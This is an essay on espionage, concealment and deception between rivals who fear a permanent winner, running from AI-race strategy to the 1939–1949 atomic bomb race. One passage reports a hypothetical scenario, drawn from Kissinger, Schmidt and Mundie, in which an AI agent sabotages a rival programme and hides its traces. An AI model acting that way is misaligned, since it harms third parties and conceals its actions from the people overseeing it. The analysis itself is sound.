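# Espionage, secrecy and deception between rivals who fear that one of them will gain lasting dominance

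## Why rivals who fear a permanent winner spy on and mislead each other

Intelligence competition is the effort by rivals to collect each other's secrets, protect their own, and mislead and covertly weaken each other. States have long practised it, and large companies do some of it too. Most of the time the stakes are limited. A government that misjudges a neighbour's new tank, for example, suffers for the mistake but usually gets a chance to correct it. The stakes are higher when rivals suspect that one of them could gain a lead that nobody would ever reverse. American and Soviet leaders had a version of that suspicion after 1945, and the race to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has revived it among companies as well as governments.

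Rivals who fear that one of them will gain lasting dominance badly want to know what the others can do and what they intend. Each also wants to control what the others believe about it, and these two aims conflict. A laboratory that stops publishing keeps its methods safer, but competitors who can no longer read about its progress have more reason to spy on it. A government that plants false reports may gain time, but its later denials become less credible, even when they are true.

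### A lead that nobody could reverse

The usual name for the feared outcome, "singleton", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. The definition is deliberately broad. It covers a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligence (an AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) that nothing else could threaten, and even a moral code that spreads everywhere and enforces itself.

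A singleton is not bad by definition, and Bostrom counts the end of arms races among its possible benefits, but he worries about what happens if one goes wrong. Today a state that ruins its economy loses ground to others, some of its people leave, and more successful neighbours show what reform might look like. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. It might also last forever, because surveillance and other security technologies could let it suppress every internal challenge. A singleton could arise from a technological breakthrough if, for example, an agency with a decisive lead in AI used that lead to keep everyone else from catching up. A rival who takes this possibility seriously has reason to fear the leader even without knowing whether it is wicked, because losing once could leave the rival behind permanently.

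Bostrom later called the lead itself a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The lead and the order that might follow from it are separate things, since the holder could decline to use it. (The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.)

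Bostrom argues that a fairly modest head start could be enough to gain lasting dominance if progress speeds up along the way. Suppose an AI project needs a year to get from human-level ability to strong superintelligence. After nine months, the AI itself drives most of its further improvement, and progress in the last three months is explosive. A project with a six-month lead would reach strong superintelligence three months before its nearest follower entered the explosive phase. A six-month lead is ordinary. In six strategic technologies of the Cold War, from the fission bomb to the missile with several independently aimed warheads, the leader was between about one month and about five years ahead of the next country.

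If that is roughly how things would go, a rival who waits for clear proof will have waited too long, so rivals start watching each other early. Bostrom expected the major intelligence agencies to begin monitoring AI research once prominent scientists thought superintelligence might be close. A powerful state might then try to acquire a foreign project through espionage, theft or bribery, or destroy it if the host country had no effective deterrent. He also thought monitoring could fail, because an ordinary software project can serve as a front, and only skilled people who read the code could tell what it was for. The leader might also plug its leaks and sabotage its competitors. If an AI ran the project, rivals would have no disgruntled employees to bribe.

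### Fear without an aggressor

Rivals may spy on and mislead each other even if none of them wants world domination. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis described how many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. He used Rousseau's story of the stag hunt to explain the problem. Hunters who cooperate catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. All of them prefer the stag, but each stays only if he expects the rest to stay, and a hunter who voices doubts about his companions gives them a reason to doubt him.

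On Jervis's account, the main driver of the dilemma is how much a state would lose by cooperating when the other side does not. If it would lose little, it can wait and see. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait for an aggressor to reveal his intentions before acting. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would already have been in grave danger by then, so it meddled in its neighbours' affairs and alarmed them. The American dispute over the hydrogen bomb was also about how much the country stood to lose. Opponents of a crash programme thought it had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead meant near-certain catastrophe. Jervis treats the loss of sovereignty as the most extreme case. A technology that might give one party a decisive strategic advantage threatens all the others with that loss, so they, like Austria, cannot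 safely wait to learn a rival's intentions.

Secrecy and spying can each provoke more of the other. A government that locks down an AI laboratory to prevent theft is acting defensively, but its rival sees the project disappear from view, as it would if the government were preparing a surprise. The rival sends more spies, perhaps only to reassure itself. The first government catches some of them and concludes that its secrecy was justified. Each side's fear is partly due to the fact that an agent who reports on a foreign laboratory's progress could also sabotage it. Misjudgment of the opponent's motives makes this worse. According to *Robert Jervis* (2000), by Jervis's Columbia University colleague Jack Snyder, Jervis's work describes leaders who overestimate how far an opponent intends the harm its actions cause, and underestimate how far those actions are a response to their own.

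### Signals, indices and what it takes to deceive

Two states in this position could relax if each could prove to the other that it meant no harm. Jervis's first book, *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), dealt with why such proof is scarce. As Snyder summarises it, Jervis distinguished easily sent signals from indices. A signal is a statement or act meant to tell a rival something, and a dishonest actor could send it too. An index is evidence that observers trust because they think it reflects the facts and either takes too many resources to fake or is too much a part of the actor to be faked. A minister's promise that her country is not building superintelligence is a signal. The electricity that a data centre draws might serve as an index, since training a large model requires power. Observers also believe some signals because an actor with other intentions would have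 to give up too much to send them.

An index is reliable only if the observer is right about what is hard to fake, and a rival who learns what the observer believes can exploit it. In 1944 the Allies kept bombing the Calais area after landing in Normandy, dropping two bombs there for every one on Normandy. Bombs are expensive, so heavy bombing looks like good evidence of where an army plans to land. The German high command believed the Normandy landing was a feint, and nineteen German divisions stayed at the Pas de Calais.

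That was deception, which means causing a rival to believe something false. Concealment means keeping true information from a rival. Lying is different from both. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, the economist Sobel (2019) proposes definitions under which a lie depends only on the accepted meaning of a message, whereas deception requires a model of how the audience will interpret it. Someone can therefore deceive a reader with a true report that the reader is sure to misread, or lie without deceiving anyone because everyone sees through the lie.

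### From the fear of a sole winner to speed before safety

*War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie, 2024) describes how the AI race would turn into a contest of spying and trickery, starting with the fear of a sole winner. Leaders already believe that a small tactical edge could decide a future conflict. Anyone who gained superintelligence might first want to make sure that nobody else got it, and would assume that the rival was thinking the same way. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, worked on AI in his last years with Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google, and Craig Mundie, a former research chief at Microsoft. Their account was published after Kissinger's death, in *Foreign Affairs* in November 2024 and in the book *Genesis*.

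Rivals can act on that wish without going to war. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, an AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision) sabotages a competing programme and hides its traces, much as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. In another, a flood of synthetic disinformation turns a rival's public against AI.

As an obvious defence, companies and countries would stop publishing research, partly to keep it from malicious users and partly to hide how fast they are moving. But the absence of papers can itself reveal a secret project, as it did in 1942 when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. Some might therefore also publish false research, using AI to make it convincing.

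Progress in AI would be hard to measure even if everyone were honest. Larger models are not always better, strength in one field may have little to do with strength in another, and a sudden breakthrough could reverse everyone's position. When rivals also deceive each other, leaders can no longer trust even their most solid intelligence. They assume that rivals are watching them and that hostile influence has distorted the reports they receive. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie conclude that leaders will plan for the worst case and put speed and secrecy ahead of safety. Some might deploy AI prematurely in the hope of deterring others.

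Most of these steps are plausible on their own, but the step from distrust to assuming the worst is the weakest. A leader who cannot tell whether a rival is ahead might decide that there is nothing to react to yet, and states live with a great deal of uncertainty about one another without panicking. Jervis's point about the danger of misplaced trust explains why a leader might still assume the worst. If reacting to a false threat wastes money and missing a real one means losing sovereignty for good, a leader need not be paranoid to plan for the real one. The argument is therefore about as strong as the belief that second place is fatal, which the three authors describe as a fear that could take hold of leaders and do not try to justify.

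Planning of this kind is not new. In a 1903 British army memorandum, part of which Jervis reprints, W. G. Nicholson compared what would happen if only Britain built a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, if only Russia did, and if both did. He favoured building, but did not list the possibility that neither country would build.

### How spying and deceiving feed each other

Rivals who have discovered deception, or merely expect it, doubt honest statements too. At the Reykjavík summit of 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share with the Soviet Union the technology of his Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against missiles. Reagan may well have meant it, but Mikhail Gorbachev took the offer for a ruse, saying that the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows.

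Stolen information has the same problem. *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981), a study of the psychology of deception, cites ten cases from Barton Whaley's collection in which an enemy obtained detailed military plans before an attack. The targets believed all five sets of fabricated plans and dismissed four of the five real ones as fakes. Ten cases are weak evidence, but there are other examples of such misjudgment. In November 1977, Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was most likely cover for an Egyptian attack, but the visit went ahead and no attack came.

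Heuer would say that the fakes did so much better than the truth because a good deception tells the target what it already thinks. People notice what they expect and interpret new facts to fit their existing beliefs, so it is far easier to reinforce a belief than to change one. Whaley looked at 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception worked in 91% of the cases in which someone tried it, and 79% of the cases exploited the target's preconceptions. Warnings of some kind leaked every time, and the targets explained them away. British intelligence found how hard it is to change a belief when it tried to discredit a German agent whom it had turned, so that Germany would trust Britain's other double agents more. However blatantly the man behaved, the Germans refused to believe that he was disloyal.

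Anyone who wants to mislead a rival must therefore first find out what the rival believes. That takes spies, or at least people who are very good at interpreting the rival's debates. A party that fears deception has to guard its opinions as well as its technology, including which estimates its leaders believe and which sources they trust. So the more each side wants to deceive the other, the more it wants the other's secrets, and catching the other side spying or deceiving convinces it that it needs to do both.

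Heuer doubts that vigilance against deception helps. An analyst who is alert to deception becomes more sceptical of all the evidence and so relies more on preconceptions. If a deceiver is reinforcing those preconceptions, the analyst will reject the wrong reports. Collecting more information does not reliably help either. In the experiments Heuer cites, extra information generally made people more confident but not more accurate. He was extrapolating from laboratory psychology to intelligence work, and he says it is hard to show that a particular historical blunder had these causes. Still, his account explains why the suspicious leaders described by Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie might end up less well informed than trusting ones.

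Secrets also lose value when they are used. Britain broke the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War and hid its success from its Soviet ally. If it had acted openly on everything it read, Germany would have had good reason to change the cipher. The same constraint applies to reassuring secrets. Suppose a spy inside a rival's AI project reports that the work has stalled. The government receiving the report cannot publish it to calm its own hawks, and even visibly easing its efforts might alert the rival to the leak. It may have to keep acting worried, and the rival, who sees only this behavior, draws conclusions from it.

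### What silence is worth

Concealment does damage even when nobody lies, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is close to a breakthrough. If the rival is close, the government's spies will notice 80% of the time. If it is not, they will raise a false alarm 10% of the time.

Out of 1,000 such situations, the rival would be close in 50, and the spies would sound the alarm in 40 of those. They would also sound it in 95 of the 950 situations where the rival is not close. Since 40 of the 135 alarms are true, an alarm should raise the estimated chance that the rival is close from 5% to about 30%. The spies would stay silent in the remaining 865 situations, and the rival would be close in 10 of those, so silence should lower the estimate to about 1.2%.

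Now the rival tightens its security, so the spies would notice a breakthrough only 20% of the time. They sound the alarm in 10 of the 50 dangerous situations and miss the other 40. They stay silent in 895 situations, including those 40, so the estimated chance of danger when they are silent is about 4.5%.

| | Spies notice 80% of breakthroughs | Spies notice 20% of breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before any report | 5% | 5% |
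| Estimate after an alarm | about 30% | about 9.5% |
| Estimate after silence | about 1.2% | about 4.5% |

If p is the prior estimate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the estimate after silence is p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]. When d falls to f, spying becomes worthless because neither an alarm nor silence changes the estimate.

Concealment gives the other side a reason to spy much more, and the additional spying produces more false alarms. Each check has a 10% chance of a false alarm. When checks detect a breakthrough 80% of the time, one that finds nothing multiplies the odds of a breakthrough by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. If concealment cuts detection to 20%, a check that finds nothing multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. It then takes thirteen such checks, if they are independent, to give as much reassurance as one did before. A rival that is nowhere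 near a breakthrough has only about one chance in four of getting through all thirteen without setting off a false alarm.

Whether the difference between 1.2% and 4.5% matters depends on what the government stands to lose. It may be considering a preventive attack, meaning one made now because it expects the rival to be stronger later. If the attack were certain to work, and the government regarded permanent domination by the rival as fifty times worse than the attack and its consequences, it would have reason to attack whenever it put the chance of a breakthrough above one in fifty, or 2%. Its starting estimate of 5% is already above that. If it can see into the rival's programme, silence lowers the estimate to 1.2%, and it holds off. If the rival hides its programme, silence lowers the estimate only to 4.5%, and the government still has reason to attack, although the rival may be hiding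 nothing except trade secrets. The numbers are invented and no attack is certain to work. But the worse and more lasting the feared loss, the lower the probability at which a leader will act, and the more it matters whether silence is informative.

The calculation assumes that the rival hides equally well whether or not it is close. If rivals hide mostly when they have something to hide, then hiding is itself a warning sign, and a rival with ordinary reasons for secrecy fares even worse than the table suggests. Analysts also make errors. Heuer found that people have trouble drawing inferences from absent evidence and often treat shaky reports as wholly reliable, and that watch office staff tend to overestimate the likelihood of whatever they are watching for. A president may well be told as fact that a rival is close when the alarm makes that only 30% likely.

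### Doubts about a permanent lead, and why belief may suffice

Jon Lindsay, who studies cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, rejects the basis of this account. His essay *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), written for Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that *Genesis* is full of contradictions. *Genesis* calls AI both a key determinant of order and an indiscriminately destabilising force. It describes leaders who cannot trust their most solid intelligence, yet also machines that kill with little uncertainty. In logic, anything follows from contradictory premises, and Lindsay thinks this is how talk of superintelligence gets its persuasive power.

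The second pair seems less contradictory than he suggests. A drone can find its target precisely while the state that sent it has no idea how far a foreign laboratory has got. He does not address a tension that looks more serious for the argument about espionage. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie write that a sudden breakthrough could reverse everyone's position and that any measured advantage may be illusory. If leads are that fragile, it is hard to see how one becomes permanent. They could reply that leaders fear the one breakthrough after which no further reversal is possible, but they would then need to give a reason to think such a point exists.

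Lindsay also puts the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches or exceeds people across cognitive work) by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero, an estimate that the pace of progress since then has made harder to defend. The best reasons to doubt that AI could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage do not depend on that forecast. They concern what the owner could do with AI even if it became extremely capable.

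*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a set of papers that Perry World House commissioned with the research organisation RAND. In it, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in a first strike, or build a perfect defence against them. He reasons that either task would be enormously complex and that nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, randomise its movements, keep its systems off networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons. If he is right, even a state with a huge economic and conventional lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Companies and states without nuclear weapons would be in a much weaker position, but the nuclear-armed governments that matter most in this rivalry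 would not need to fear being disarmed or conquered.

Speed is the other sore point. Bostrom's example works because progress in it is explosive at the end. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's argument, agreed that very fast change could give someone a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Short of that, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. For a team with a billion dollars, even a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries, and he thought it likelier that someone would seize a dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would plunder everyone else. (The budget has dated. Lindsay cites a forecast of $3 trillion in cumulative US data-centre investment by 2029.)

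Spying gives reason to doubt that leads last, because it helps followers copy leaders. In many of the Cold War races that Bostrom examined, the laggard benefited from espionage. If all rivals steal from each other, none may get far ahead. But Bostrom argues that a follower can fall too far behind to benefit, because the leader has moved on to methods that the follower can no longer use. Nobody knows how large that gap would have to be in AI.

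Even if these doubts about the technology are justified, leaders act on what they think it can do. Jervis argued in 1978 that decision makers respond to how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, applies this point to AGI. He argues that a disarming first strike may be a technical fantasy, but the fear that a rival will soon be capable of one could still motivate a preventive attack.

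Some writers on AI do believe that one side could gain lasting dominance. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons, and that authoritarian states could use it to conquer the world. He also fears a close race in which both sides abandon caution, and he wants much tighter security at American laboratories to prevent one. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) proposes a secure national project that is part of an offensive counterintelligence effort from the start. Counterintelligence means detecting, blocking or exploiting a rival's spying, but here it also includes disrupting similar projects abroad. Those operations would quickly adopt new capabilities that could give America more time. A Chinese official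 who read this would have reason to be alarmed, whether or not superintelligence is possible.

Mueller's reply makes Lindsay's complaint about hype more important, if anything. Lindsay notes that AI companies, defence contractors and procurement offices all benefit from the prospect of a foreign country winning the AI race. If belief alone can start the competition, then people who exaggerate that prospect for profit help cause it, even where they are wrong about what AI can do.

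Openness might reduce the fear of a permanent winner. In the collection's opening paper, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed makes companies and states cut corners. The worked example favours Kreps on transparency, since silence from a visible rival is much more informative than silence from a secretive one. But her proposal requires the race to be both fast and open, and a party that thinks it is close to winning or losing has a strong motive to become secretive.

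Fearon's argument could also calm such a race if both governments accepted it and each knew that the other did. But again, neither could easily convince the other through signals, because a government that secretly feared for its nuclear deterrent and was preparing to act first would announce that it felt secure, just as one that trusted its deterrent would.

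## The atomic bomb race: secrecy, theft and mistaken estimates, 1939–1949

The atomic bomb was the first weapon that made great powers fear what a rival could do if it alone had one. From 1939, scientists and officials in Britain and the United States feared that Germany would build one first. After August 1945, the Soviet Union faced a real American monopoly, and Americans wondered how long it would last. Archives in Washington and Moscow have since released many of the relevant papers, so historians can compare what each government believed with what its rivals were doing.

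### The gap in the journals

Two German chemists, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered nuclear fission in Berlin at the end of 1938. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases energy and neutrons that can split more nuclei. Physicists in several countries soon asked whether such a chain reaction could power a bomb, and at first they published their work openly. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, asked his colleagues in 1939 to keep their results secret, but a French team published anyway. American physicists did not set up a voluntary system for withholding papers until 1940.

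By then Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Birmingham, had published a method for calculating critical mass, the amount of material needed to sustain a chain reaction. In *David Holloway’s Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), Holloway, the historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, says that two groups used the method. Peierls and Otto Frisch concluded that a bomb would take kilograms of highly enriched uranium rather than tons. The Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton arrived at ten kilograms. Peierls later recalled wondering whether to publish the paper.

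The German invasion of June 1941 halted most Soviet nuclear research. Georgy Flyorov, who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, wanted it to resume, but he could not persuade his colleagues or government officials. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he was serving as a lieutenant when he noticed that recent foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear topics. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

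Ptak, a dealer in old science books, points out that the Nazi–Soviet pact of 1939 gave Americans a political reason not to respond to Soviet work on fission. But the pact could not explain why Americans had stopped publishing their own work. By removing that work from the journals, the censors left a gap that unintentionally pointed to the research they were hiding. To avoid leaving a gap, they would have had to keep publishing harmless or false papers on fission.

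Flyorov's letter may not have mattered much, because Soviet spies had already delivered something better. In July 1941 a British government committee known as MAUD reported that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. A Soviet agent, almost certainly John Cairncross, passed on the report, and it reached Moscow in October. Nothing happened for months. The German army was approaching the city, and a weapon that was years away could not stop it. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, also suspected a trap, because the material from Cairncross and his fellow agents seemed too good. (Like the genuine war plans in Heuer's cases, it was real.)

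Reports of German bomb research then arrived by a different route, and on 28 September 1942 Stalin ordered a small project under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books in 1995, thought it unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference. Another review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, says Beria first drew Stalin's attention to the Western plans, in early 1942. Beria may simply have passed on reports he did not fully trust.

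### Racing a project that had stalled

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* reports that the German army was already recruiting physicists that September, a month before Albert Einstein's letter of warning reached President Roosevelt. When Allied raids later damaged a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for reactors, the Germans quickly rebuilt it. Many people believed Germany might be as much as two years ahead, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

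The German project stayed small. Holloway cites an estimate that it involved about 1,000 people in all. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what he would need to build a bomb, Heisenberg named such a modest sum that Speer decided the physicists were not serious. Historians still argue about whether Heisenberg misunderstood the physics, lacked enthusiasm or held back on purpose.

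The Allies found this out very late. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the American-led programme to build the bomb), sent a scientific intelligence mission to follow the armies into Europe. Army intelligence named it Alsos, which a colleague then told Groves was Greek for "groves". He kept the name because changing it would have attracted attention. In November 1944 the mission's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic weapon and was far behind even in reactor research. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* reproduces a passage in which he later wrote that this was eight months before the first American test.

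It was also more than two years after Heisenberg's meeting with Speer. By then the Manhattan Project had its factories, its staff and another possible use for the bomb, against Japan. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon, once he learned there would be no German bomb. Almost everyone else stayed, and the project continued even though it had begun out of fear of Germany.

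American attention was already moving to the Soviet Union. Shortly after the fighting in Europe ended, the Alsos team entered a German town the night before Soviet troops were due to occupy it and took a large stock of radium without telling them. American forces also removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from the future Soviet zone, and Groves had a uranium plant north of Berlin bombed. Soviet intelligence learned about the uranium removal and the bombing, and could see from them how badly the Americans wanted to keep such material from Moscow. A Soviet team searching Germany found about 100 tons of uranium oxide that the Americans had missed. Kurchatov reckoned that it saved him a year in building his first experimental reactor.

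### Security at the Manhattan Project

In June 1943 Roosevelt wrote to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, that the atomic bomb project needed stricter secrecy than other highly secret military work. Liu describes the security measures in *停更学术期刊,让美国原子弹计划露了馅*. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) contacted recruits' close relatives or former employers. Fences and checkpoints surrounded the three main sites, which were all far from big cities. Coloured badges limited where builders and junior technicians could go and what they could know, and some workers did not know what the project was for.

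Dividing up knowledge this way slowed the work and sometimes made it dangerous. Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos, recalled that workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant were storing enriched material in quantities that could have set off a chain reaction. Nobody had told them what it was for, so they did not know the risk. They could store it safely only after the army let Feynman explain the physics. Inside Los Alamos, Oppenheimer insisted that scientists from different divisions discuss their problems together, because the design depended on all the divisions. Groves disliked this, and his worry was justified, because the openness allowed a spy in one division to learn about the whole bomb.

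Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, notes that the security officers listened to telephone calls and read mail but did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, the most important of these spies, came under suspicion only in 1949, when American codebreakers deciphered a wartime message from the Soviet mission in New York.

### What the spies delivered

Fuchs was a German Communist refugee who came to Los Alamos with the British team. Theodore Hall was nineteen when he decided to give secrets to Moscow, and decades later he said he had wanted a balance of power. Wellerstein is suspicious of that explanation and sees youthful arrogance as well. David Greenglass, a machinist, also spied. In 2019 historians identified a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, who is the subject of a Los Alamos paper called *Oscar Seborer*.

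The Soviet spies' most useful information concerned plutonium. Plutonium splits spontaneously so often that a simple gun design, which fires one piece into another, would start the reaction too early and ruin the explosion. A plutonium bomb therefore needs implosion, in which surrounding explosives squeeze the core from all sides at once. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to experiment on, so the problem was new to them. In June 1945 Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the American bomb, and Kurchatov and Khariton copied the design for their first test.

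Even so, the Soviets could not simply use what they had stolen. Kurchatov was not allowed to tell most of his colleagues about the spying, so he suggested ideas in meetings and proposed promising lines of research (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). His scientists admired his intuition, and many assumed another group was working on the same problems. Khariton knew the source but had his team recheck all of Fuchs's data, in case some of it was wrong. Hiding the source and rechecking the data took up part of the time that the theft saved.

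Estimates of that saving are usually a year or two. Burr (2009), in a collection of declassified documents on the first Soviet test, gives this range, and the Federation of American Scientists (1994) cites estimates of about two years. Wellerstein thinks the figure is hard to estimate because Soviet scientists redid the work and because most of the labour in building a bomb goes into producing the uranium or plutonium. The dates support his caution. Fuchs described the bomb in June 1945, but the reactor that would make its plutonium did not start until June 1948, so even a finished design could not have produced a bomb in those three years. Spying probably saved more time by showing early on which methods were worth building a factory for.

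The stolen secrets did not make Soviet leaders hurry either. Spies' reports had supported a research project for nearly three years before Hiroshima, but in May 1945, when they already knew a great deal about the Manhattan Project, Beria and Kurchatov were asking for only 400 more people. At Potsdam in July, President Truman told Stalin that America had an unusually destructive weapon. Stalin already knew about it, but Holloway thinks that Hiroshima still came as a shock. The bombing led Stalin to make the bomb the state's highest priority two weeks later, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, most in mining and construction.

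Holloway thinks that Truman could have reduced the mistrust by telling Stalin plainly what Stalin already knew and proposing to discuss how to handle the bomb after the war. He admits that Stalin might have heard this as a threat. The two governments did not discuss the substance of the matter until June 1946.

### Estimates that became more precise and less accurate

The United States tried to predict when its atomic monopoly would end. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the Central Intelligence Agency's (CIA's) forecasts, and Burr adds one that analysts issued after the Soviet Union had already tested its bomb.

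| Date of estimate | When the first Soviet bomb was expected |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951; doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest; most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Unchanged |
| 20 September 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949.

The analysts had expected to follow Soviet progress through scientific papers and some secret sources, but the papers had stopped appearing. They turned instead to the Soviet uranium supply, which they thought they could measure. Britain and the United States had bought up the best foreign ore, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little of its own. In August 1945, Soviet officials indeed did not know where their uranium would come from. But in 1946 they found large deposits in the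 Soviet zone of Germany, and they were also mining usable ore in the Urals.

There was good evidence that the estimates were wrong. An engineer at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. A source at the plant later supplied shipping papers showing that some of the calcium went to a Soviet uranium works, and CIA tests confirmed that it was pure enough for this use. Thirty tons of calcium a month could have produced up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. At that rate the Soviet Union would have used up all the uranium that analysts believed it had, including ore still in the ground, in less than four years. The analysts decided that the programme must be doing badly, rather than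 that the Soviet Union had more uranium than they thought.

They were working backwards from a fact they trusted too much, and they discounted other clues. As late as 1950, they did not think that spying on the Manhattan Project had helped the Soviet Union. The mid-1949 estimate, which the National Security Archive has published, mentions a Soviet plant that looked as if it was for extracting plutonium, but cautions that this reading of the evidence might be wrong. An accurate report may even have added to the mistake. The 1948 estimate, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, says that the highest Soviet authority was seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in 1947. Kurchatov had promised a bomb for that year and was running late, but his project could still be years ahead of the timetable Washington expected.

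Pavel Sudoplatov, a former Soviet intelligence officer, suggested that Soviet deception had misled the Americans about uranium. Steury rejects this and attributes the error to the old surveys. Moscow concealed a great deal, but it did not need to plant the false belief because American analysts already held it.

The episode also counts against Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie's idea that leaders who cannot see a rival's progress will assume the worst. The Allies assumed the worst about Germany, but American analysts found reasons to worry less about the Soviet Union, which was at least as secretive. In a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, Houghton contrasts the failure to foresee the Soviet bomb test of 1949 with the correct assessment of Germany in 1944. However, the assessment of Germany came from captured papers and scientists, and nobody could capture a Soviet laboratory to get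 similar evidence.

### A secret test that did not stay secret

The Soviet government said nothing about its test because it did not want to give the United States a reason to speed up American weapons work. It did not know that the American air force was flying aircraft to look for radioactive debris, flights that had become regular only by the spring of 1949. On 3 September, an aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive particles on its filters. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events had caused the previous 111. Further air samples, and rainwater collected by the navy, convinced government scientists that this one came from an atomic explosion. Truman announced the test on 23 September.

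The Soviet government responded by trying to suggest, falsely and without admitting to a test, that it had possessed the bomb since 1947. Its spies in the British embassy meanwhile found out how the Americans had detected the explosion. The loss of the monopoly helped prompt NSC 68, an American policy paper of April 1950 that recommended a huge increase in military spending. Soviet leaders had hoped to avoid this reaction. Truman had also announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb. Within weeks of his announcement, Beria had decrees drafted for a Soviet one, and Stalin signed them at once.

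### Inspection, monopoly and preventive attack

Before any of this, the two countries had discussed putting atomic energy under international control. In March 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run all dangerous atomic work. Bernard Baruch, whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, made it tougher. Under his version, described in Summerscales's *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026), inspection would be compulsory, violators would face sanctions, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to block either. The United States would start destroying its bombs only after the system was in place.

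Soviet leaders had reason to regard these inspectors as spies. To certify that a country had no hidden bomb project, inspectors would have to visit its mines, factories and laboratories, the same places American intelligence was struggling to learn about. American intelligence had no direct evidence even of the uranium in the Urals. In a war, bombers could also use a list of the sites to find their targets. And the Soviet Union was building a bomb in secret, so even honest inspectors would have found the project.

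Stalin also suspected that the plan was meant to make the American monopoly permanent. The Soviet Union would stop its work at the start, while the Americans would keep their bombs until later and their knowledge for good. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed disarmament first and controls afterwards. Washington refused, fearing that the Soviet Union would keep building in secret once American bombs were gone. Each side was right that the other's plan would leave it exposed. Peierls, following Holloway, thought that Stalin would have rejected the American plan even if it had kept the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, likewise conclude that several causes were each enough to make the talks fail.

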